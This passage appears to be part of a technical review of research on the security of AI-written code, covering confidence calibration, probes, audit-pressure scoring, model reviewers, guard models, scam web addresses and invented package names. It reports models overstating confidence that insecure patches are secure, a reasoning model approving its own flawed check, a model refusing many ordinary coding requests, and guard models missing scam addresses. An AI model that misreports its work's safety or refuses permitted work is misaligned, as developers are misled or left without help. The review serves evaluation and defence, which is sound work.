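| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17% | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.14 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.06 | 38.3% |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and the constant guess beat each of them by a wide margin. Temperature made almost no difference.

False trust is the share of all programs that are insecure despite high confidence, and for GPT-4o-mini it was 33.9%. Siddiq and colleagues write at one point that about 33% of the model's high-confidence programs are insecure, but the actual share is much higher. Only 14% of all its programs were secure, so even if every secure program had received high confidence, about 70% of the high-confidence programs would have been insecure.

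Token probabilities did worse, with an ECE of about 0.80 for both models. Their average confidence was above 0.9, although fewer than one in five programs was secure. A poorly calibrated score can still be useful, since a simple rescaling can often correct it. The study's four calibration measures don't include AUROC, so they don't measure how well token probabilities ranked the programs. *SPLASH* provides better evidence on ranking.

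With vulnerabilities listed first, GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to 0.09 at temperature 0.8. The share of secure programs barely changed, so the improvement came mostly from generally lower confidence. Lower confidence suits a benchmark where most code is insecure, but the model's answers were no better than a constant guess at identifying the secure programs. At temperature 1 its Brier score was 0.12, while a constant guess would have scored 0.11. For Gemini, listing vulnerabilities raised the ECE to 0.70 at temperature 0.

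### Broken code and insecure code

Part of the overconfidence comes from how Siddiq and colleagues set up the question. They told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but labelled any program that failed them "not secure", regardless of the model's answer about its security. About 64% of GPT-4o-mini's programs failed the tests. A model could answer the question correctly for such a program and still count as overconfident.

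Siddiq and colleagues removed this problem by calculating the ECE on only the working programs, which meant discarding between 46% and 86% of the programs. The ECE fell by between 31% and 39%, to 0.294 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.153 for Gemini and 0.286 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, so a large part of the overconfidence remained on code that worked.

Siddiq and colleagues also separately asked each model how likely its code was to work, and every model was worse calibrated on that question than on security. They suggest that insecure patterns are visible in the code, whereas failures often depend on missing packages or other conditions that aren't. That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. The reported gaps imply that Qwen3-Coder-Next gave its programs, on average, about a 91% chance of working and a 26% chance of being secure. Only 14% worked and 6% were secure. Because both actual rates were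 so low, the lower estimate was bound to be closer. The smaller gap for security therefore doesn't show that the model was better at telling which programs were insecure than which would fail.

### Why agreement looks perfectly calibrated

Every model had an ECE of almost exactly zero when the confidence in each program was the share of samples for the same task that were secure. If 5 of the 20 programs for a task are secure, all 20 get a confidence of 0.25, which equals the share that are secure. The two match for any task, so the ECE would be near zero even for a model that wrote mostly insecure code.

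This confidence figure is the same for every program written for a given task, so it can't tell secure programs from insecure ones within that task. Its AUROC there is 0.5, the same as guessing. It is also unavailable in practice, because computing it requires running the security tests, and a developer who has those tests can look at each program's result instead.

Without the tests, a developer can measure only whether the samples resemble one another or behave alike. This agreement is not guaranteed to be calibrated, because all the samples can share a flaw.

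### Confidence in patches to real projects

Siddiq and colleagues then moved from single functions to 125 tasks from AICGSecEval, a benchmark based on real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. Each prompt described a known vulnerability, supplied up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code and asked for a patch. The researchers built the patched project, ran its functional tests and tried an attack. They also asked the model how confident it was that the patch was secure.

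The paper contains two sets of single-file results for stated confidence, and its comparison with repositories uses the lower set. The table shows both.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, single files, main results | 0.463 | 0.254 | 0.414 |
| ECE, single files, repository comparison | 0.411 | 0.161 | 0.241 |
| ECE, repositories | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.734 |
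| False trust, single files, main results | 33.9% | 17.5% | 38.3% |
| False trust, single files, repository comparison | 16.9% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| False trust, repositories | 83.2% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

Between 70% and 83% of the patches were insecure and had high confidence, which is much worse than either baseline. About 83.6% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were insecure in total, so nearly all of its insecure patches had a confidence of at least 0.8. A developer who reviewed only the low-confidence patches would have caught almost none of the insecure ones.

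The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as in the size of their projects. In SALLM, the model writes a new function from a prompt that doesn't point out the security risk, while in AICGSecEval it is told to repair a vulnerability that the prompt describes. A model may well report high confidence on AICGSecEval simply because it has just followed the prompt's instructions.

Many of the patches also failed to build, and Siddiq and colleagues counted those as insecure because they couldn't attack them. By their calculation, which uses the higher baseline, build failures account for 82% of the rise in ECE for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Among patches that did build, the ECE was close to 0.5 for all three models. For GPT-4o-mini, that is only slightly worse than its main single-file result of 0.463. Most of its apparent decline came from failing to identify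 patches that didn't compile, which any developer would discover on trying to build the project.

All three models were well behind the strongest ones by late 2026, and two of them are small models designed for speed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how overconfident a current leading model is. The arithmetic behind the agreement score applies to any model, as does the advice to build and test code before asking how secure it is.

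### Whether models prefer vulnerable code

Another way to use token probabilities is to check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a vulnerable piece of code or to its fixed version. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis et al., ICST 2026) made this comparison on 2,516 pairs from real projects. It used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

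In one pair from the numerical library NumPy, the vulnerable version checks an array's size only after handling part of the array. The fix moves the check to the start. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B assigned the vulnerable version a total log-probability of −300.22 and the fixed version −305.13. The difference of 4.91 makes the vulnerable version about 135 times as probable as the fixed one.

The paper's headline result is that models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases. That figure includes every pair in which the models favoured the vulnerable version on at least one of three measures: total log-probability, average probability per token, or average entropy. By total log-probability alone, the models preferred the fixed version in only 15% to 16% of pairs. But the fixed version had a higher average probability per token in 73% to 76% of pairs and lower average entropy in 72% to 76%.

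Length is the most likely reason for the contradiction. Every extra token lowers the total, and the fixed snippets were on average 71 to 136 tokens longer, since fixes often add checks. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) describes another collection of pairs, in which the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time. Always calling the shorter version vulnerable would be right about as often in those pairs as the models in Melo and colleagues' study preferred the vulnerable version in theirs, which was about 84% to 85% of the time.

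Melo and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their result, because the difference in length barely correlated with which version won (−0.078 for CodeLlama-7B). This is weak evidence, because if ten extra tokens are enough to make the fixed version lose, a hundred will produce the same result, so the correlation can be small even when length decides most pairs. Comparing versions of nearly equal length would be more convincing. The paper lists sensitivity to length among its limitations.

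Melo and colleagues defend the total by arguing that it determines which version a model will write. But a model generates one token at a time and doesn't compare finished programs. There are also many ways to write a secure version, each with a small probability, so a model could write secure code most of the time while giving any particular fix a lower probability than the vulnerable version it is compared with.

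The results per token are closer to what a detector would use, and they favour the secure version in about three quarters of pairs. The AUROC in *SPLASH* was lower, at 0.61, but this task is easier because people wrote both versions and the two differ by a known fix. A detector usually has to judge a program that the model wrote, with no fixed version for comparison. Length may also have helped the fixed versions, since longer snippets give the model more context for predicting later tokens.

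### Signals inside the model

The model's hidden states may contain information about security that its output probabilities don't reflect. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* trained probes to tell vulnerable code from fixed code and, unlike Melo and colleagues, compared versions of similar length. On 564 pairs in which the two versions differed in length by less than 5%, the median probe across 67 models scored 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. A method based only on the words in the code scored 0.64. But on the 125 pairs in which the fix made the code shorter, the median probe fell to 0.55, because the probes had learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add.

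Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked for a signal of insecure code before the model had written anything. They made small random changes to the prompts in CWEval and recorded how the resulting code changed. DeepSeek-Coder-33B wrote a secure program from one original prompt, but a typo that turned "otherwise," into "otherwiseV" led it to leave out the check that stops files in an archive from being written outside the destination folder.

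Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict whether the code would both work and be secure. The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each of three open models. It was 0.753 for flaws in handling input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for unsafe settings, such as a weak encryption key. They suggest that a missing input check affects the function's overall structure, which the hidden state may already reflect. An unsafe setting, however, can depend on a single token much later.

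The probes' AUROC of 0.70 is well above the 0.47 for generation uncertainty on CWEval, but the two figures measure different things. Each probe was trained on variations of the prompts for one weakness in one language and tested on other variations of the same prompts, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on a new task. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work did about equally well, so some of the signal is probably about bugs rather than security.

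### Choosing among samples

Uncertainty can still help a developer choose among several programs. Rahman and colleagues studied cases where a model had written both secure and insecure working programs for the same task. Choosing the program with the lowest generation uncertainty gave a secure one 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice.

The true advantage may be smaller. The paper's breakdown by model gives overall figures of 60% and 53%. On a smaller sample of 148 tasks and six models, uncertainty did no better than chance (52.5% against 52.9%). The benefit also varied widely between models. Choosing by uncertainty raised the secure share from 50% to 67% for Granite-3.3-8B but made no difference for DeepSeek-Coder-33B.

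Even a reliable advantage would matter in few cases. The 11 open models and 899 tasks make 9,889 combinations, and only 1,305 of them (about 13%) had both a secure and an insecure working program to choose from. In the rest, the choice among working programs could not affect whether the chosen program was secure.

Rahman and colleagues found that choosing programs by the model's uncertainty helps mainly by avoiding programs that don't work. Most of the benefit is therefore gone once functional tests have removed the broken programs. Among the chosen programs that did work, 79% were secure, compared with 74% for random choices. When nobody has run functional tests, ranking the samples by uncertainty is a reasonable way to decide which one to test first, and it takes almost no extra compute if the token probabilities are already available.

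## Having a model review the finished code

A model that writes an unsalted password hash with near certainty may still point out the missing salt when someone shows it the code and asks about security. A review needs only the finished program, so one model can review code written by any other.

### Why review can find what writing missed

When a prompt doesn't mention attacks, a model writing code predicts what usually follows such a prompt, which in public code is often the insecure version. Discussions of flaws and fixes tend to follow a request for a security review, so the request makes the model's knowledge of security relevant to its next prediction. During review, the model can also see the whole function, including where a user's input ends up. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) add in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that writing a correct change can require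 exploring many options, while a few targeted checks are often enough to show that a proposed change is wrong.

*SoK* tested knowledge of secure coding separately from the ability to write secure code. It turned 456 published rules for secure coding into 6,382 questions with fixed answers, and four systems averaged between 86% and 97% correct. The share of their programs that both worked and were secure was about 48 percentage points lower on CWEval and 73 points lower on BaxBench. The size of the gap means little, because easier questions would widen it and many of the programs failed because they didn't work rather than because they were insecure. But the systems answered so many questions correctly that ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain most of the flaws.

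In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) took 89 programs in which their company's analyser had proved a vulnerability and asked the five models that wrote them to review the code. The models caught 70 (79%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. However, every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged all code as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

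In a 2023 experiment, reported in *Navigating (in)security of AI-generated code*, Ambati, Ridley and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether programs each had generated were secure. Bard flagged all 244 of its Python programs as insecure, including the ten labelled vulnerable. ChatGPT flagged 14 of its 22 vulnerable programs (64%) and, by calculation from the paper's totals, 262 of the other 570 (46%). Some of the flags on the other programs may have been right, because the labels came from static analysers, which can miss vulnerabilities.

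Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, already draft and reread their code. *SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) examined the reasoning of six such models. Depending on the model, 13% to 36% of working programs were insecure on the CWEval benchmark and 43% to 61% on the SecCodeBench benchmark. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by a user. Its reasoning first listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid, but the check it then drafted covered only slashes and empty strings. The model reread the draft, concluded that the check was sufficient and delivered it unchanged. The prefix `evil.com#` passes this check and sends the request to the attacker's site.

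Even when the reasoning mentioned security or vulnerabilities, 5% to 61% of the programs failed a security test, depending on the model and benchmark. Counting words is a crude measure of attention to security, but rereading a draft evidently doesn't guarantee that the model checks whether the code can be attacked. That is a good reason to ask for this check in a separate step.

### Asking for a verdict or for line numbers

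The simplest review is a yes/no question. Rahman and colleagues show a model the task and the program, ask whether the program contains a security vulnerability, and require the answer "Yes" or "No". They don't wait for the answer but read the probabilities of the two possible first tokens:

$$v(P) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 30% and "No" 50%, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.375. Scores like this can rank several programs, but they don't show where the flaw is.

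A model judge can name the vulnerable lines instead of giving a score. *Security of LLM-generated Code* used GPT-4o this way for six CWEs that CodeQL's queries had failed to find. The prompt told GPT-4o to act as an expert, listed the six CWEs and asked for only high-confidence findings. For each finding, GPT-4o had to return the CWE number, the line, a short explanation and a way to prevent the flaw. This output is more useful than a score because a developer can check the explanation. It is less useful for ranking programs, because two programs with one flagged line each are tied.

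Judges can also give credit for a defence that doesn't work. *SoK* had language models decide whether working programs followed the relevant security principles, and compared their decisions with the results of real attacks. In 287 cases, the attack succeeded although the judges had decided that the program followed the principles. One program checked that a value for a web response header was valid UTF-8 text, and the judges accepted this as input validation. But line breaks are valid UTF-8, and an attacker needs only a line break to add headers. In another 1,100 cases, the judges found the expected practice missing but the attack failed, often because the program had a different defence. Asking a judge what a particular attack would do to the code is therefore better than asking whether the code "validates its input".

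According to research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), the choice of model and the wording of the prompt also affect the answers. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a literature review, finds that language models often match or beat other vulnerability detectors but often raise more false alarms. The models' accuracy also varies with the programming language, the length of the code and the position of the flaw.

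### Audit pressure

Rahman and colleagues' own method, audit pressure, measures how much less likely the reviewing model, called the auditor, is to copy each piece of the program when told to look for vulnerabilities. The method produces a score for the program and a ranking of its statements.

1. Remove the comments but keep the line breaks. Otherwise a comment such as `# prevent path traversal` could persuade the auditor that a check exists.
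2. Show the auditor the task and the program under two instructions. One asks for a review for security vulnerabilities, as an attacker would do it, and the other for a review of readability and style. Both tell the auditor to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
3. Feed the program's own tokens to the auditor as if it were copying them out, and record the probability it gives each one. The auditor doesn't write anything itself. This technique is called teacher forcing.
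4. For each token, subtract the log-probability under the security instruction from the log-probability under the style instruction.
5. Set negative differences to zero and add up the rest within each statement.
6. Use the largest statement score as the score of the program.

For token $c_t$, statement $s$ and program $P$,

$$d_t = \log p_{\text{style}}(c_t) - \log p_{\text{sec}}(c_t), \qquad AP(s) = \sum_{t \in s} \max(d_t, 0), \qquad AP_{\max}(P) = \max_{s} AP(s)$$

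where each probability also depends on the task, the program and the tokens already copied.

One DeepSeek-Coder program checks a user's expression against a list of forbidden words and then passes it to `eval`. Under the style instruction, the auditor gave the program's own token after `eval` a probability of 51%. Under the security instruction, it gave that token less than 1% and put 74% on `(ast`, which begins code that would first parse the expression safely. The token's score is therefore above $\ln(0.51/0.01) \approx 3.9$. The line with `eval` got the highest score in the program.

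The subtraction removes effects unrelated to security. If a variable has a confusing name, the auditor may be less likely to copy it under either instruction, and the two effects roughly cancel. The method can also detect missing code. If the auditor would add an ownership check to `delete_account`, it would start writing the check where the program has `accounts.remove`, so that line would get a high score although nothing in it is wrong.

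Adding up the differences over the whole program would penalise long programs, which are often the secure ones, because small random differences accumulate. If the differences in a secure program were pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected total over $n$ tokens would be $\sigma n/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and 500 tokens, that is about 20, far more than the 3.9 from the token after `eval`. If the program had 30 statements of at most 20 tokens each, the largest statement score would average less than 2, by Rahman and colleagues' bound.

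### The assumption behind the probabilities

Rahman and colleagues also interpret the score as a probability, which requires an assumption they call competing edits. Let $h_{\text{style}}(t)$ be the probability that the auditor, having copied everything before token $t$, writes something different at $t$ under the style instruction. Let $h_{\text{sec}}(t)$ be the same for the security instruction. They assume that there is a probability $\lambda_t$, at least 0 and less than 1, such that

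$$1 - h_{\text{sec}}(t) = \big(1 - h_{\text{style}}(t)\big)(1 - \lambda_t)$$

Under the security instruction, the auditor copies a token only if it starts neither an ordinary edit, of the kind it would make for style, nor a security fix there. The two events are independent, and a security fix starts at that token with probability $\lambda_t$. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives $d_t = -\log(1-\lambda_t)$. The score of a statement is then $-\log(1-\pi_s)$, where $\pi_s$ is the probability that a security fix begins in that statement, given that none began earlier. A score of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of 98%.

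The assumption fails wherever the security instruction makes the auditor more willing to copy a token. This probably happens often, because a style review invites changes, such as renaming a variable, that a security review has no reason to make. Setting negative differences to zero keeps the formula usable but doesn't make the assumption true. Even if the assumption held, 98% would be the chance that this auditor starts a fix there, not the chance that an attacker could exploit the code. The score is safer to use as a ranking, which doesn't need the assumption.

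### Choosing a secure program

Rahman and colleagues tested the ranking on the 1,305 groups of samples that contained both secure and insecure working programs. The main auditor was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that also produced the yes/no verdicts.

| How to choose among working programs | Secure choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.0% |
| Fewest findings from static analysers | 55.7% |
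| Lowest generation uncertainty | 64.7% |
| Lowest audit pressure, generator as its own auditor | 67.5% |
| Lowest yes/no score, 32B model | 74.2% |
| Lowest audit pressure, 32B auditor | 74.3% |

With the 32B auditor, audit pressure closed a little under half of the gap between random and perfect choice. It did almost as well with only two programs to choose from (73.2%, against 50% at random). Rahman and colleagues chose all their settings using 70% of the tasks, and on the remaining 30% the advantage over random choice was still about 20 percentage points.

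The yes/no question did just as well at picking the safest of several programs, so the two instructions and the subtraction add nothing measurable for that task. The yes/no question also takes one pass through the model instead of two, which makes it the better option for a team that only wants to make that choice.

Some of the programs chosen without functional tests didn't work. Among the working ones, 87% were secure when chosen using the 32B auditor, compared with 79% when chosen using uncertainty.

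Scores are much less reliable for comparing programs written for different tasks. For CWE-352, in which a website accepts a request that another site has tricked the user's browser into sending, audit pressure had an AUROC of 0.33 across tasks and the yes/no verdict had 0.11, both worse than guessing. Among programs written for the same task, audit pressure beat guessing for 16 of the 17 CWEs with enough data. A low score is therefore a reason to prefer one program over another for the same task, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

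### Finding the vulnerable statement

Audit pressure is more useful than a verdict when a developer wants to know where to look. On 4,091 insecure programs, the 32B auditor ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% and among the top three in 85%. A random order would do so in 9% and 26%. The auditor ranked the vulnerable statement first in 98% of programs with three to six statements and in 29% of those with 36 or more, where a random order would do so in 3%.

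The correct locations again came from static analysers, so Rahman and colleagues ran a second test on 808 pairs of reference solutions from SecCodePLT, where the secure version shows which line had to change. Audit pressure ranked that line first in 77% of pairs, versus 27% for a random order. This is good evidence that the method can locate flaws that analysers miss, at least in short Python functions.

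### A frontier model as the judge

The 32B auditor is far from the strongest model available, so Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, identify the vulnerable lines. To limit the cost, they used a sample of 148 tasks and six generators.

| Method | Secure choices | Vulnerable statement first |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.9% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol naming lines | 68.0% | 70% |
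| Yes/no verdict, 32B model | 75% | – |
| Audit pressure, 32B auditor | 76.7% | 54% |

The judge was clearly better at locating flaws. It was somewhat worse at choosing programs, but only 120 groups offered a choice, and the 95% intervals overlap (62.7% to 73.6% for the judge and 69.2% to 83.3% for audit pressure). This sample cannot establish the unqualified claim in the paper's abstract that audit pressure chooses better than a frontier judge.

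The format of the answers may also have hurt the judge's results, since a list of lines often leaves two programs tied. A frontier model that compared the candidates directly might well choose better than either method, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test this. The judge cost $7.30 per 1,000 programs, and audit pressure took 20 to 35 minutes per 1,000 on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

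### Models that audit their own code

Replacing the 32B auditor with the model that wrote the code lowered the share of secure choices from 74.3% to 67.5%, and the drop was largest for the smallest model. The table shows seven of the eleven open models.

| Generator | Secure choices: random | Uncertainty | Self-audit | 32B auditor | Vulnerable statement first: self-audit | 32B auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
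| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56% | 66% | 50% | 84% | 41% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53% | 62% | 76% | 81% | 54% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 50% | 67% | 58% | 68% | 55% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 52% | 61% | 77% | 60% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 54% | 64% | 57% | 68% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 25% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 54% | 74% | 77% | 55% | 67% |

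A self-audit can work only if the model knows the secure alternative and its predictions change when the instruction mentions security. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model probably meets neither condition, and its choices were no better than random. It still ranked the vulnerable statement first in 41% of its insecure programs, compared with 10% for a random order, so its review contained some information about security. The 7B Qwen model chose better from its own programs than the 27B one did, so size isn't the only factor. Each row is based on only 68 to 153 groups, so differences of a few points mean little.

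A model might also review its own code badly because it prefers its own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that most such preferences are about appearance. When Claude Haiku compared its solutions with DeepSeek's, it chose its own 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions in 63% to 64% of the same comparisons. When only one solution had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), Claude chose it 84% of the time. Once the code had a uniform style, no individual preference was statistically significant. Removing comments before a review, as Rahman and colleagues do, should therefore reduce this bias. Their 32B auditor was also one of the eleven models that wrote the programs, but leaving out its own programs didn't change the result (74.5%).

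### Training a model to score security

The reviewers described so far rely on instructions alone. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal representations separate vulnerable from secure code more accurately than the models' answers to standard prompts, so training might make better use of what a model has learned. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder as a process reward model, which scores a program piece by piece. It judges each piece using only the code up to that point, so it can flag a problem before the program is finished.

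The training data includes pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. A script splits each function into steps at the blank lines, and any step that the fix changed gets the label "vulnerable". For each step $t$, the model estimates the probability that it is secure. The step's score $r_t$ and the program's score $R$ are

$$r_t = p_t(\text{secure}) - p_t(\text{vulnerable}), \qquad R = \sum_t w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

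The weights $w_t$ make the riskiest steps count most, and a smaller $\tau$ strengthens this effect. For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6 have an ordinary average of 0.37, which would suggest a secure program. With $\tau = 0.5$, the third step gets 90% of the weight and the program's score is −0.46.

SecCodePRM's accuracy varies greatly between collections of mostly human-written code. On SVEN, a small hand-labelled collection, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the best earlier method and 51% to 55% for prompted language models. On pairs from PrimeVul, its accuracy was 97%. On complete programs from PreciseBugs, which can exceed 20,000 tokens, it caught 67% of the vulnerable ones, but nearly half of the programs it flagged were not vulnerable.

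The highest scores need some caution. Yu and colleagues excluded two datasets from training because vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as secure ones, so a model could have learned to judge by length. A trained scorer can also learn to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, as the probes in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* did. The F1 score combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that are correct. SecCodePRM had a perfect F1 of 100 on unfinished programs from PreciseBugs, but 59 on complete ones. The perfect score seems more likely to come from an easily learned pattern in the labels than from perfect detection of flaws in half-written code.

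The results on generated code are more modest. Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM to choose among 20 programs per task on CWEval. This raised the share of chosen programs that both worked and were secure by 13%, but it also raised the share that worked by 11%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from choosing programs that work, which functional tests could also have done.

### Reviewers in larger projects

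OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex models and uses it on every proposed code change within the company. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, and giving GPT-5 the same abilities helped it find more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures cover all kinds of bugs, not only security flaws.

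The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its results on Codex's code fell more steeply when it had less computing time. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues suggest only that model-written code may be harder to check. The test included only bugs that earlier reviews had found, so it can't measure how many others the reviewer missed.

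*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) studied reviews of whole web applications that language models had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. The review reports usually gave a location and a suggested repair, but their reliability varied, and even detailed reports did not always lead to an application that was secure and still worked. Results were best when the model repaired a single file and worst when it repaired a whole project.

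## Checking for malicious functionality

A reviewer who looks only for flaws can approve a well-written program that serves an attacker. For example, a program might salt and hash passwords correctly with bcrypt but also send each password to an outside server. To catch this, the reviewer has to check what the program contacts, installs or runs. Whether that behaviour is malicious often depends on facts that aren't in the code, such as who owns a web address.

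### Scam addresses in ordinary answers

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency platform that had no official interface for automated trading. The script sent the private key to the user's wallet to a scam site, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) built an automated audit to find out how often models write such code.

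The audit starts from two public lists of scam sites, from which 28,570 pages were still readable. Language models read the text of these pages and wrote programming requests based on it. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each answered about 265,000 of the requests. A script then extracted the web addresses from the code and sent them to three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged at least one of its addresses.

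On average, 4.24% of the programs were malicious. The rate is probably lower in normal work, because the audit's requests were meant to lead a model to the scam page, and some even named the site. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 requests. Of those, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address or domain, so in those cases the models may have copied it from the request.

Chen and colleagues then built a benchmark, Innoc2Scam-bench, from requests that had led all four models to a scam address. Three people checked that the requests were ordinary coding tasks. Of the 1,377 that remained, 1,035 don't mention a scam site. Seven newer models, all released in 2025, wrote malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of them. Chen and colleagues chose requests that had already exposed the problem, and they describe these rates as stress-test results, not estimates for normal use.

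The table separates refusals from programs in which the detectors found nothing. The "no flagged address" column is calculated from the paper's counts. The few remaining answers were incomplete or contained no code.

| Model | Malicious | Refused | No flagged address | Malicious share of completed programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 45.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 67.1% | 24.7% |
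| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 53.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 53.7% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the lowest malicious rate but also wrote the fewest clean programs. Its lead over GPT-5 came mostly from refusing requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, 22.3% of its programs and 25.6% of GPT-5's were malicious, a difference that was not statistically significant. Refusing is sensible when the user names a scam site, and Gemini-2.5-Pro refused half of those requests. But it also refused 37% of the requests that named no such site, which is a real drawback for developers.

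The results can also change over time. Every request in the benchmark had originally led GPT-4o to produce a scam address, but when Chen and colleagues repeated the test in November 2025, only 50% did. They suggest that OpenAI had updated the model. Some of the drop may also come from selecting requests that had produced a scam address once, since they won't necessarily do so again.

### Address checks and guard models

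Errors in the detectors lead to errors in the labels. A legitimate site that criminals briefly hijacked may stay on a blocklist after its owner recovers it, and a new scam site isn't on any list until someone reports it. The second problem appeared in the audit, where the requests that named no scam site produced 7,134 distinct malicious addresses, 4,451 of which were missing from the two lists the audit had started from.

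The obvious defence is to run the detectors on generated code before the user receives it. Chen and colleagues consider this necessary and knew of no production model with such a check. Their experiment can't measure how well it would work, because the same detectors decided which programs in the study were labelled malicious. They would therefore catch every program with that label, while a scam address that none of the three detectors flagged would count as safe.

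Many companies instead rely on guard models, which classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues gave three of them the malicious programs from the benchmark:

- Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 flagged eight of about 3,440 programs, although the researchers had added "use of scam API/website" to its list of unsafe categories.
- OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of 3,452.
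- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, flagged 291 of 3,452 (8.4%). When it also saw the user's request, it flagged 517 (15%).

A guard model has little evidence that a program is malicious if its only malicious part is an address that looks like any other. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its addresses worked better, but the model still produced malicious code for 29.4% of the requests, compared with 50.0% without web search.

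This test included only malicious programs, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and even 8.4% might be no better than flagging at random. *Poly-Guard* (2025) shows why false alarms matter, although it covers requests for insecure code rather than malicious functionality. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 45.8% of the unsafe requests and 45.5% of the safe ones, barely better than chance. Another tool, LLM Guard, flagged 30.8% of the unsafe requests but only 0.8% of the safe ones. When the guards checked the answers as well as the requests, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 71% of the unsafe cases and 60% of the safe ones.

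### Packages that don't exist

A model can also help an attacker by inventing a package name, which the attacker then registers. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs packages automatically would run the attacker's code in its own environment.

Detection looks easy, because package registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) are public. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of commands for the language Go, defines two rates:

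$$\text{hallucinated-package rate} = \frac{|H|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{vulnerable-package rate} = \frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

$G$ is the set of packages a model names, $H$ the ones that don't exist, $E$ the ones that do, and $V$ the existing packages with known vulnerabilities. The study counts a Go package as invented if its web address can't be reached, so it could miscount a real package during a temporary outage.

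In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) checked package names much more carefully. He collected 199,840 answers from five models in April 2026 and looked up the package names in the live registries in November. He counted a name as absent only if two separate lookup methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer, because a package that existed in November may not have existed when the model suggested it.

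| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

Refusals also distort this comparison. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention and the best rate per answer, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code in 31.5% of cases.

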